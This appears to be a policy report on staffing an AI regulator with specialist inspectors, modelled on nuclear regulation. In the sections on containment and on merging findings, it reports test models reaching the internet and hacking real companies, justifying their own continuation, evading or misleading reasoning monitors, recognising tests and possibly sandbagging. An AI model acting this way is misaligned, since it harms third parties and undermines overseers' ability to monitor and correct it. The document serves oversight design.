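Specialists in chemical and biological misuse would judge how much a model would help someone attempting such misuse. Tests of knowledge cost little and are easy to repeat, but a person can know the right answer and still ruin an experiment. A better test is to give one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary internet access, then compare how many in each group complete a harmless laboratory task about as difficult as the harmful one.

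Such trials have to be large. Let *p*₁ be the success rate without the model and *p*₂ the rate with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. If the model doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, this comes to about 430 in each group. A company that tries 30 people in each and finds no clear difference has learned very little. Few developers could repeat a trial of the necessary size for every model, so inspectors will often have to judge whether results from an older model still apply.

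Cyber tests are easier to score because an AI agent, a model that can use software to carry out a task, either retrieves a protected file from a practice network or doesn't. The cyber specialist has to judge how closely the practice network resembles a real one, which may have staff watching for intruders.

These tests can also be dangerous. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI tightened its test environments, network access and permissions after an unreleased model reached external systems during an internal cyber test. A regulator that examined models only at release would have examined this one too late to prevent the incident.

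Autonomy deserves a separate specialism because nuclear power has no real counterpart to a model that helps to design its successor. Evaluators give a model long software or research tasks and compare it with skilled people. These tests stop being useful once models complete nearly all of them, and a model that does well on a well-defined task may not do as well on a real project. Inspectors would therefore also want the company's own records of how much of its research the model does and how often staff have to correct it.

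### The model's behaviour and the quality of the tests

In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had judged Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, meaning risk from a model's own aims, and it found no new concerning alignment-related properties in Opus 5. A regulator would need two kinds of specialist to assess these claims.

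A statistician can test the comparison. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks, and that each model receives a different random selection of tasks. The standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.069,

so the 95% range is about 14 percentage points either way. Equal scores are consistent with a real improvement of 10 points. Giving both models the same tasks usually narrows the range, as does using more of them.

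A model that is worse "overall" than its predecessor could still be better at virology, because the overall score is an average across subjects. The statistician can ask for a separate score for each subject, and the biologist can judge whether a rise in one of them matters.

The evaluation specialist must also ask how hard the testers tried. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time. Failure on a weak test is therefore little evidence that the model lacks the ability, just as a superficial check is little evidence that a valve works.

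Specialists in model behaviour have the hardest job on the list, which is to find out whether a model behaves well because it has the intended aims or because it detects that it is being tested. They can compare its behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, and read the text it produces while working through a problem. Some also use interpretability: they measure activity inside the model and try to work out what that activity represents.

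The nearest nuclear specialism is fuel and core, because it concerns how the central object behaves under changing conditions. But physicists have good equations for a chain reaction, and nobody can predict from a model's weights what it will do in a new situation. In structural integrity, companies often prove their inspection methods on metal with known flaws. AI researchers can similarly plant a hidden aim in a model and ask a separate team to find it. Success would give some confidence in the method, though an aim that arose by accident might be harder to detect than a planted one.

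### The barriers around the model

Misuse safeguards work somewhat like a reactor's protection system. Programs called classifiers screen messages for signs of danger and may block an answer. Unlike a reactor fault such as a burst pipe, however, a person misusing a model can try different ways to avoid detection.

Average refusal rates can therefore mislead. Suppose that each attempt to obtain a forbidden answer has a one in 1,000 chance of success. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts will succeed at least once with probability

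1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

If the company notices the attempts and closes the account after 20 of them, the probability falls to about 2%. The same specialist should therefore judge both the barriers and the monitoring. Real attackers learn from failure and open new accounts, so the specialist would need to test both with people who do the same.

Monitoring also depends on human factors, because staff have to review what a classifier flags. A service might handle 10 million conversations a day, of which ten are dangerous. A classifier that catches nearly all ten and wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in 1,000 would still produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, so staff would find roughly one real case in every 1,000 alerts. A classifier specialist might call this excellent performance, but a human factors specialist would ask how many alerts one person can read carefully, and how carefully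 they still read late in a shift.

The same inspector could examine whether a junior employee can stop a launch and whether managers respond to bad news. Aviation, medicine and nuclear power have methods for studying such questions, and most would need little change. Developers and governments have given these methods less attention than model tests, perhaps because the field's founders were mainly computer scientists.

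Containment and information security belong together because both concern the boundary around a model. Banks and armed forces have long experience of keeping thieves out, but much less of dealing with an insider that is software, can try thousands of routes quickly and has permission to run code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* accepts that this risk can arise before release, and extends the company's risk assessments to some internal uses of models that might circumvent oversight.

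Separate inspectors for containment and cyber misuse are more likely than a single inspector to bring disagreements between the two specialisms into the open. A regulator might combine the roles because both deal with hacking, but their interests may conflict. The misuse specialist wants a realistic test, perhaps with an internet connection, while the containment specialist wants as few connections as possible.

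### Does persuasion need its own specialist?

Persuasion is the least certain candidate for a specialism. Social scientists can measure fairly reliably whether a conversation with a model changes people's opinions, but they have more trouble showing that a small change lasts, affects behaviour or amounts to manipulation. The closest nuclear comparison is radiological protection, which also deals with effects that may be tiny for each person but important across a population.

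Whether a regulator needs its own experts on manipulation depends on which risks the law makes it responsible for. The AI Office needs them, because harmful manipulation is among the main risks in the EU's code. A regulator responsible only for mass deaths or very large financial losses could hire a contractor when a safety case depended on the subject. That regulator should still ask its security and human factors inspectors whether a model could persuade an employee to give it access.

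The other nine candidates each cover a question that a regulator would face in almost any serious case, but they do not all need their own department. For example, a small regulator might give threat modelling to one of the misuse teams, provided a named person was responsible for it.

### There is little settled practice to judge against

An ONR inspector usually starts from relevant good practice, of which AI has much less. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the whole debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent". The NYU Stern Center notes that experts generally regard safety benchmarks as contested. Even the UK AI Security Institute's methods are under examination, as its parent department, DSIT, sought outside help with its *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2025). A critic could reasonably object that ten specialists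 would lack agreed standards for assessing a developer.

ONR faces a smaller version of this problem with every novel design. Its inspector had to borrow from other industries to judge Holtec's water-filled containment, and ONR developed some of its guidance during assessments. A regulator can hire specialists before practice is settled, because much of the practice comes from their early work.

The objection does limit what those specialists could conclude. An inspector of model behaviour might often have to report that nobody can yet tell whether a claim is true. ONR used a similar category for Holtec, but it could wait because nobody was about to switch on the reactor. A new AI model may already be finished and running inside the company.

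Another risk of written guidance is that developers might train models to pass a regulator's tests if it published them too early. The Commission's private evaluation tools should reduce this risk, although they make it harder for outside scientists to find mistakes.

### One model underlies every claim

Unlike a reactor's pump and pressure vessel, which are separate objects, a model's knowledge of biology, skill at hacking and tendency to deceive all come from the same weights. If the model recognises tests and deliberately performs badly, the findings on biology, hacking and autonomy could all be wrong at once, however carefully each specialist has worked.

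This is a good reason not to treat their reports as independent evidence. It is a weaker reason to abolish the specialisms, because a generalist would receive the same false results and know less about each subject. The regulator should make the model behaviour specialist responsible for the common assumption and require the others to say how far they rely on it.

The shared weights also affect how long a specialist's conclusion stays valid. Replacing one pump in a reactor leaves most of the welds unchanged, but further training can change a model's behaviour in every field. Developers often compare each model with the last, as Anthropic did with Opus 5 and Fable 5. This saves work, but a mistake about the older model carries over to the newer one. American regulators missed the danger from the 737 MAX's unchanged sensor in much the same way. An AI inspector should occasionally ignore the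 comparison and assess a model from scratch.

### Small generalist teams would be faster

Anthropic published system cards on 28 May, 24 July and 1 September 2026, 57 and 39 days apart. ONR usually asks companies to allow three months for a permission, and it spent 18 months on one step of the Holtec assessment. A regulator working at that pace would still be assessing one model when the next two appeared. Four or five capable generalists in one room could reach a view in days, and they would probably lose less information between disciplines.

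Nuclear assessment timetables are too slow for frontier AI, but dividing the work among specialists need not cause much of the delay. Specialists can write their expectations, build tests and learn how a company works before a model exists. They can also work in parallel. A small core team could identify which claims have changed in each new submission and call in only the specialists needed to assess them. The Commission's plan for multidisciplinary case teams would allow something like this.

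Generalists would be best at sorting cases. They could let a minor update through quickly and notice that a new release needs more attention. They would be less reliable when a company presented a detailed argument about virology or a new interpretability method, because they might not know what to ask. A regulator that relied on them alone would tend to accept a confident explanation, since nobody on its staff could contradict it.

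Some assessments would still take longer than a developer wanted. ONR does not let a company's deadline limit the depth of an assessment. Doing the same in AI would be expensive, and a law would have to give the regulator the power to make a company wait.

### The experts are scarce, or work for developers

Akerman, a law firm, notes that the Illinois law draws on private experts and that the state's own expertise may be lacking. The state may struggle to build that expertise because developers can pay far more than a public body. The Commission's posts also begin with a one-year contract, which it can extend to six years in total. The few experts outside the companies may also end up advising several governments. SecureBio has worked for both the American centre and the AI Office, so a gap in its biological tests could affect both.

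The shortage is worse in some specialisms than in others. Universities, hospitals, banks and armed forces already employ statisticians, biologists, security engineers and human factors specialists who have never worked for an AI company. They would need to learn how frontier models work, but a regulator could teach a good statistician that more easily than it could teach a machine learning engineer what a biologist learns in ten years of laboratory practice. Expertise in interpretability and automated AI research is much more concentrated in AI companies, so a regulator may have to recruit from them and manage the conflicts of interest.

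The new laws deal with some of these conflicts. In Illinois, an auditor and a developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. California will forbid auditors to seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, which would have given more protection but might have discouraged good candidates.

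Contractors could do much of the testing, provided that an employee makes the regulatory judgement, as ONR requires. The regulator could then manage with 20 inspectors, two in each of ten specialisms. That is half the number of posts that the Commission expects to offer in 2027, although its new staff will also include lawyers and administrators and will enforce other parts of the AI Act. Two per specialism is close to the minimum, because a single specialist would have no colleague able to check a difficult judgement and might leave for a developer halfway through a case.

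## How an AI regulator could combine its specialists' conclusions

Suppose a regulator with these inspectors also has the legal power to stop a release. A developer asks to offer a new model to the public and claims in its safety case that the model will not give anyone serious help in making a biological weapon. This example and its figures are invented.

### Four favourable reports

Four inspectors report to the lead. This regulator has separate inspectors for misuse safeguards and for monitoring, although one person could judge both.

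| Specialist | Finding | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | The model knows enough to help a novice, but the release is acceptable | The misuse safeguards hold |
| Misuse safeguards | The safeguards stop 99% of serious attempts, so the release is acceptable | Monitoring catches nearly all the rest |
| Monitoring | Monitoring catches 95% of attempts, so the release is acceptable | The model's written reasoning stays informative |
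| Model behaviour | The model shows no harmful aims, so the release is acceptable | Nobody depends on its written reasoning to learn what it is doing |

A lead who only counted the four approvals would miss that they depend on one another and can fail together, even if each inspector has judged their own subject correctly. The monitoring inspector relies on the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem, but the behaviour inspector doubts that this text is still a good guide. If the doubt is justified, monitoring may not work. The safeguards inspector then has no reason to expect anyone to catch the attempts that get through, and the biology inspector has accepted a dangerous model because of safeguards that nobody can vouch for.

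The model's written reasoning matters because a careful user can split a dangerous question into parts that look harmless. Monitoring software may find nothing wrong with the messages, but it may detect a note in the reasoning that the questions together seem to add up to a weapon. If the model stops writing such notes, the software loses its best evidence.

Suppose people make 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse the model, and 1% of them get past the safeguards. If monitoring misses 5% of those ten, the number that succeed is

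1,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.5 a year,

or one every two years. If the attempts that get past the safeguards are also hard to monitor, and monitoring misses 60% of them, the number is

1,000 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 6 a year.

The monitoring inspector may still have measured the 5% correctly. Suppose the inspector tested the monitoring on all 1,000 attempts and it missed 50, including six of the ten that passed the safeguards. Monitoring then missed 60% of the attempts that could have succeeded. The overall rate was still 5% because the safeguards had already stopped the other 990 attempts, and monitoring missed only about 4% of those.

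A better test would use only attempts that had passed the safeguards. Even ten of these would usually be enough to tell the two rates apart. If monitoring really missed 5% of such attempts, it would miss four or more of the ten in only about one test in 1,000, and if it missed 60%, it would miss fewer than four in about one test in 18. The monitoring inspector would have no reason to run this test without knowing how the safeguards inspector meant to use the result.

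The behaviour inspector may be unable to say which rate is right. With one chance in five that the written reasoning has stopped being useful, the expected number of successful attempts is

(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 6) = 1.6 a year,

more than three times what the monitoring report implies.

Developers have begun to report doubts of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with its GPT-6 Astra model, reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The finding came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI still considered Astra better aligned overall. A new model can therefore be better aligned, which is the behaviour inspector's main concern, and still weaken the monitoring inspector's evidence.

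### A register of dependencies

The lead could find the conflict by keeping a register of the conditions each conclusion depends on. For each condition, the register would list the inspectors who rely on it and the inspector who judges it.

| Condition | Who relies on it | Who judges it | Current finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The misuse safeguards hold | Biology | Misuse safeguards | Accepted, if monitoring works |
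| Monitoring catches nearly all attempts that get through | Misuse safeguards | Monitoring | Accepted, if the written reasoning is informative |
| The written reasoning is informative | Monitoring | Model behaviour | Doubtful |
| The test environment had no internet access | Biology, misuse safeguards | Containment | Nobody has checked |

The lead would start with any condition that nobody has accepted and look up which inspectors rely on it, then who relies on those inspectors' findings. The lead would trace the doubtful written reasoning to monitoring, then to the misuse safeguards, and then to biology. The problem in the bottom row is different, because two inspectors have used test results without knowing whether the test was isolated.

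*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to a developer's own argument, using Assurance 2.0, an existing method for building and checking safety cases. If investigators can neither confirm nor dismiss a doubt about a claim, that claim stays "unsupported", and so does every claim above it in the argument. The paper also includes a checklist for developers, which covers circular reasoning, words that change meaning partway through a case, and separate safety cases with incompatible assumptions. Applying these checks to the reports of a regulator's specialists goes beyond what the paper proposes.

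Reactor developers already keep something similar. During the SMR-300 assessment, Holtec maintained a register of commitments, assumptions and requirements, which ONR found adequate. That register tracks what the company has promised to do, so a lead inspector would not learn from it that two of ONR's own specialists disagreed about an assumption.

The AI regulator's register could also show when specialists' findings depend on one another in a circle. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR was more confident in this because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A regulator deciding before release would not have that record. Even after release,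 a clean record is good evidence only if somebody would have noticed an incident. If the behaviour inspector relies on the clean record, the record relies on monitoring, and monitoring relies on the behaviour inspector's view of the model's written reasoning, then the three findings support one another with little independent evidence.

Any register will omit conditions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic tries not to reward or penalise a model for its written reasoning during training, because this might teach the model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that several configuration errors caused a fraction of its training runs to reward or penalise that reasoning anyway. A monitoring inspector could have read the company's policy, found it sound and relied on reasoning that training had already affected. Asking each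 inspector what could make a condition false might reveal a problem like this, but asking only for a list of assumptions probably would not.

### The boundary between testing and containment

In 2026, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that a model under test had reached the internet by mistake and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An outside company, Irregular, ran each test to measure the model's hacking ability. Developers normally switch off some misuse safeguards for these tests to find out what a model can do, so it is more important to isolate the test.

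According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told its models that they had no internet access. A misunderstanding with Irregular had left the connection open, and neither company knew until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. Meta also called the access inadvertent, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog. Google's test took place in May, and Irregular said that the model should not have had internet access, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

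In the spring, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and blocked outgoing connections from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, especially outside ones. One inspector could have reported favourably on Anthropic's network, and another on its test questions, without either examining the connection between an outside test and the internet.

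The companies described responsibility differently. Anthropic said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and, according to the security news site OODA Loop, learned of the incident from Irregular. Google said its model stopped after detecting that it had reached real companies. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google did not think it needed to make the matter public, because its safety checks had worked as intended.

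The basic facts are in dispute. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic describes three. Freestone (2026), in *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error*, summarises Irregular as saying the models were "operating with permitted internet access", which is hard to reconcile with what the developers believed. A regulator could have avoided much of this confusion by requiring the developer and the tester to agree in writing, before each test, whether the model would have internet access and who would check this.

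Some of the changes since then would do this. Irregular cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them, according to a source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor the model while it works. Anthropic also tells them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the model can follow the instruction even if a configuration error makes the original statement false.

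However, Irregular told CyberScoop that a realistic test sometimes requires controlled internet access, which isolation rules out. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave an Anthropic model access in a separate test, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. Anthropic's new default is to give no access. If a test of an unreleased model needs it, Anthropic and the tester are supposed to determine first whether they can detect and stop a model that goes beyond its permitted scope. An AI regulator could ask its evaluation and containment inspectors to answer the same question together, since neither group can answer it alone.

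OpenAI's models were involved in similar incidents with Irregular, so at least four developers depended on one contractor's set-up. An inspector who read only one developer's safety case might consider the contractor a minor detail. A register covering every developer would show that one mistake could affect evidence across the industry.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, after reading the models' reasoning more closely, rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence and measuring activity inside the models, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been too willing to cause harm to complete a task. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misalignment this severe. The open connection was a fault, but a lead who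 accepted it as the whole explanation might never have sent the case to a behaviour specialist.

The same analysis supports the behaviour inspector in the release example. Anthropic tested its new monitors of written reasoning on records of the incidents and found that they would have missed the one it considered most worrying, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the surroundings as simulated. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

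### Vetoes, written answers and permission to say "cannot tell"

After the conflict appears in the register, the lead still has to decide about the release. Barrett and colleagues have published a way to quantify confidence in an AI safety case. Three other possible rules are inferred from ONR's practice and from what developers and their reviewers already do: a veto for some specialists, a duty to answer dissent in writing, and a formal finding that no judgement is possible.

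OpenAI must complete an alignment evaluation before its staff can use a model like Astra internally, and the evaluation can block that use, which makes it close to a veto. A regulator might give its containment inspector a similar power to block dangerous tests. Whether a test environment is isolated is a fairly definite question, a refusal may delay the work by only a few days, and wrongly allowing a test can harm people who never agreed to take part.

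A veto for the behaviour inspector is harder to justify. Methods for judging a model's aims are so immature that an honest inspector might have to refuse almost every release. The regulator would then come under pressure to replace the inspector or redefine the question the inspector must answer, and the veto would protect people less than it seemed to.

The regulator could instead require the lead to answer the behaviour inspector's objection in writing before allowing a release. Under ONR's dispute procedure, a written judgement is produced only if somebody starts a dispute, whereas this rule would apply to every objection that could change the decision. In the example, the lead could not answer by citing the monitoring report, because its conclusion depends on the assumption that the behaviour inspector doubts. The lead would need separate evidence that monitoring still works on the attempts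 that get past the safeguards.

METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report shows why the reasons matter as well as the verdict. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis. It suspected that the model might have recognised some of the alignment tests, and noted minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. A reader who knew only that METR agreed would not know which claims to check again for the next model.

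Anthropic's experience also suggests the risk of letting people dismiss warnings too easily. Its automated monitors flagged some training environments as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the warnings as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Requiring the lead to answer an objection in writing would not prevent every such mistake, since a lead can make bad reasons sound convincing, but it would let the objecting inspector challenge those reasons before the release.

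The behaviour inspector may only be able to conclude "I cannot tell". ONR accepted that answer for parts of the Holtec design, and could leave the open questions for a later application. An AI regulator would have to state what the developer may do while such questions remain open. Otherwise, the developer could treat an open question as permission.

A sensible default would be to assume the worse of the plausible answers and ask whether the release is still acceptable. In the example, that means planning for six successful attempts a year. The developer could add monitoring that watches what users and the model do without relying on the written reasoning. If this caught 70% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the number would fall to 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 a year. The developer could also offer the model only to organisations it had vetted. If that reduced the number of serious attempts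 from 1,000 to 50, the result would be

50 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.3 a year,

even with the worse miss rate. The calculation assumes that vetted organisations' staff are no better than the public at evading the safeguards, which the regulator would have to check.

This rule could make inspectors too cautious, because nobody can later prove "I cannot tell" wrong. To discourage that, the regulator could ask inspectors who give this answer to describe the evidence they would need to reach a judgement and estimate how long it would take to obtain. The behaviour inspector, for example, might ask for a week of tests on disguised attempts. If an inspector could not describe any such evidence, the lead would know that delaying the decision was unlikely to improve it.

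### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence in a small part of a safety case about cyber misuse. That part claims that if someone used a model for a new type of attack, people would detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. The argument consists of three claims based directly on evidence and four supporting claims about why each step is valid.

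For illustration, they assigned 60%, 90% and 80% to the three claims based on evidence, and gave figures for the supporting claims too. Multiplying all seven figures gave 20% confidence that the argument held. Adding up the doubts and subtracting the total from 100% gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

They then asked how confident someone would need to be in each component to have 95% confidence in the whole. If *p* is the confidence in each, adding the doubts gives

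7*p* − 6 = 0.95, so *p* ≈ 0.993.

Multiplying gives *p*⁷ = 0.95, which leads to almost the same answer. Confidence in every component would therefore have to be about 99.3%, for one fragment of one safety case. Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence this high would be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future.

They also say that both methods assume the claims are independent, but only multiplication does, as the earlier example of 21 claims showed. Adding the doubts is therefore safer for an AI model, because a single weakness in the model may affect several claims.

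The figures may mean less than they seem to, because somebody has to estimate them. Barrett and colleagues suggest using several language models instead of human experts in a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates and revise them after seeing each other's reasons. This would make the exercise easier to repeat. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. The regulator would also be depending on the judgment of AI models when deciding how far to trust an AI system.

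Confidence in an argument also differs from the risk the argument is about. An inspector might be 95% confident that no more than one attempt a year will succeed, or 60% confident that none ever will. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer can state the level of risk in the claim itself, and that a less ambitious claim may be easier to support. For the release example, "no more than one successful attempt a year" would be more useful than "the safeguards are adequate", because all four inspectors could see how their findings affected the figure.

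A calculation may help most in deciding what to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues propose ranking doubts by how much they would affect the conclusion, how likely they are to be justified, and how much work it would take to settle them. The doubt about written reasoning would rank near the top on all three measures. If justified, it could mean 12 times as many successful attempts, OpenAI has reported a similar decline in a real model, and a small targeted test could reveal much of the effect.

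### Reviewing what has changed

Even a reactor design can change while a regulator is assessing it. Holtec continued to develop the SMR-300 in the United States during the 18 months of Step 2. Where the design had changed significantly, ONR assessed it in less depth because it saw little value in examining a version that Holtec was abandoning. A regulator that assessed every new AI model from the beginning would have this problem far more often.

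The regulator could review a developer's standing arrangements once, including network security, monitoring, test methods and the people responsible for them, and then review only what has changed with each new model. The developer would submit a list of differences for each model, and the lead would use the register to identify which earlier conclusions they affected. METR (2025) used similar evidence in an earlier review for Anthropic, where it considered how closely the model resembled previous generations.

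The saving could be large. Suppose that a full review takes 400 working days of inspectors' time, of which 300 go on the standing arrangements and 100 on the model itself. Five developers each release four models a year. Full reviews would take

5 × 4 × 400 = 8,000 days.

Reviewing each developer's arrangements once a year and only the differences for each model would take

5 × (300 + 4 × 100) = 3,500 days.

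Twenty inspectors who each work 220 days a year supply 4,400 working days. They could not complete the full reviews in that time, but they could complete the shorter ones and use the remaining 900 days to repeat three of the reviews of standing arrangements.

They might need those days, because a change that looks unimportant can affect the arrangements. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used "looped Transformers" in Astra, a design in which the model passes information through some of its layers repeatedly. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. A developer might list such a change as an efficiency improvement and truthfully say that its monitoring software was the same as before, even if the reasoning the software reads had become much less informative.

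A more capable model can also make unchanged security arrangements inadequate. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security for work involving Astra because it had determined that such models might have critical cyber capability. A significant number of training and evaluation jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to systems that met the new standard. An inspector who had approved the old arrangements for the previous model would have had to reassess them, even if OpenAI had changed none of its servers.

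Standing arrangements can also become inadequate without a new model. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its systems could check them. It paused changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. If a regulator had approved the checking process a year earlier, that approval would have been out of date.

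Small changes can accumulate, too. Suppose that the regulator treats any increase of up to half in the monitoring's miss rate as minor. Each new model raises the rate by exactly that much over the last. After six models, a rate of 5% has become

5% × 1.5⁶ ≈ 57%,

and no single submission has contained a major change. To avoid this, the regulator should compare each model with the version in its last full review as well as with the model's immediate predecessor.

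Approval of standing arrangements should therefore expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year. The regulator should also reopen the relevant part early if a developer changes a model's architecture or how it trains the model's written reasoning, if a model reaches a new level of dangerous capability, or if an incident shows that a condition in the register was false. The incident could be at another company. Anthropic began checking its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a serious incident, and had identified three cases by the next day.

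Anthropic's quick search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar or worse severity. A regulator that reopened an approval after an incident would have to ask what the developer had found and how it had searched.
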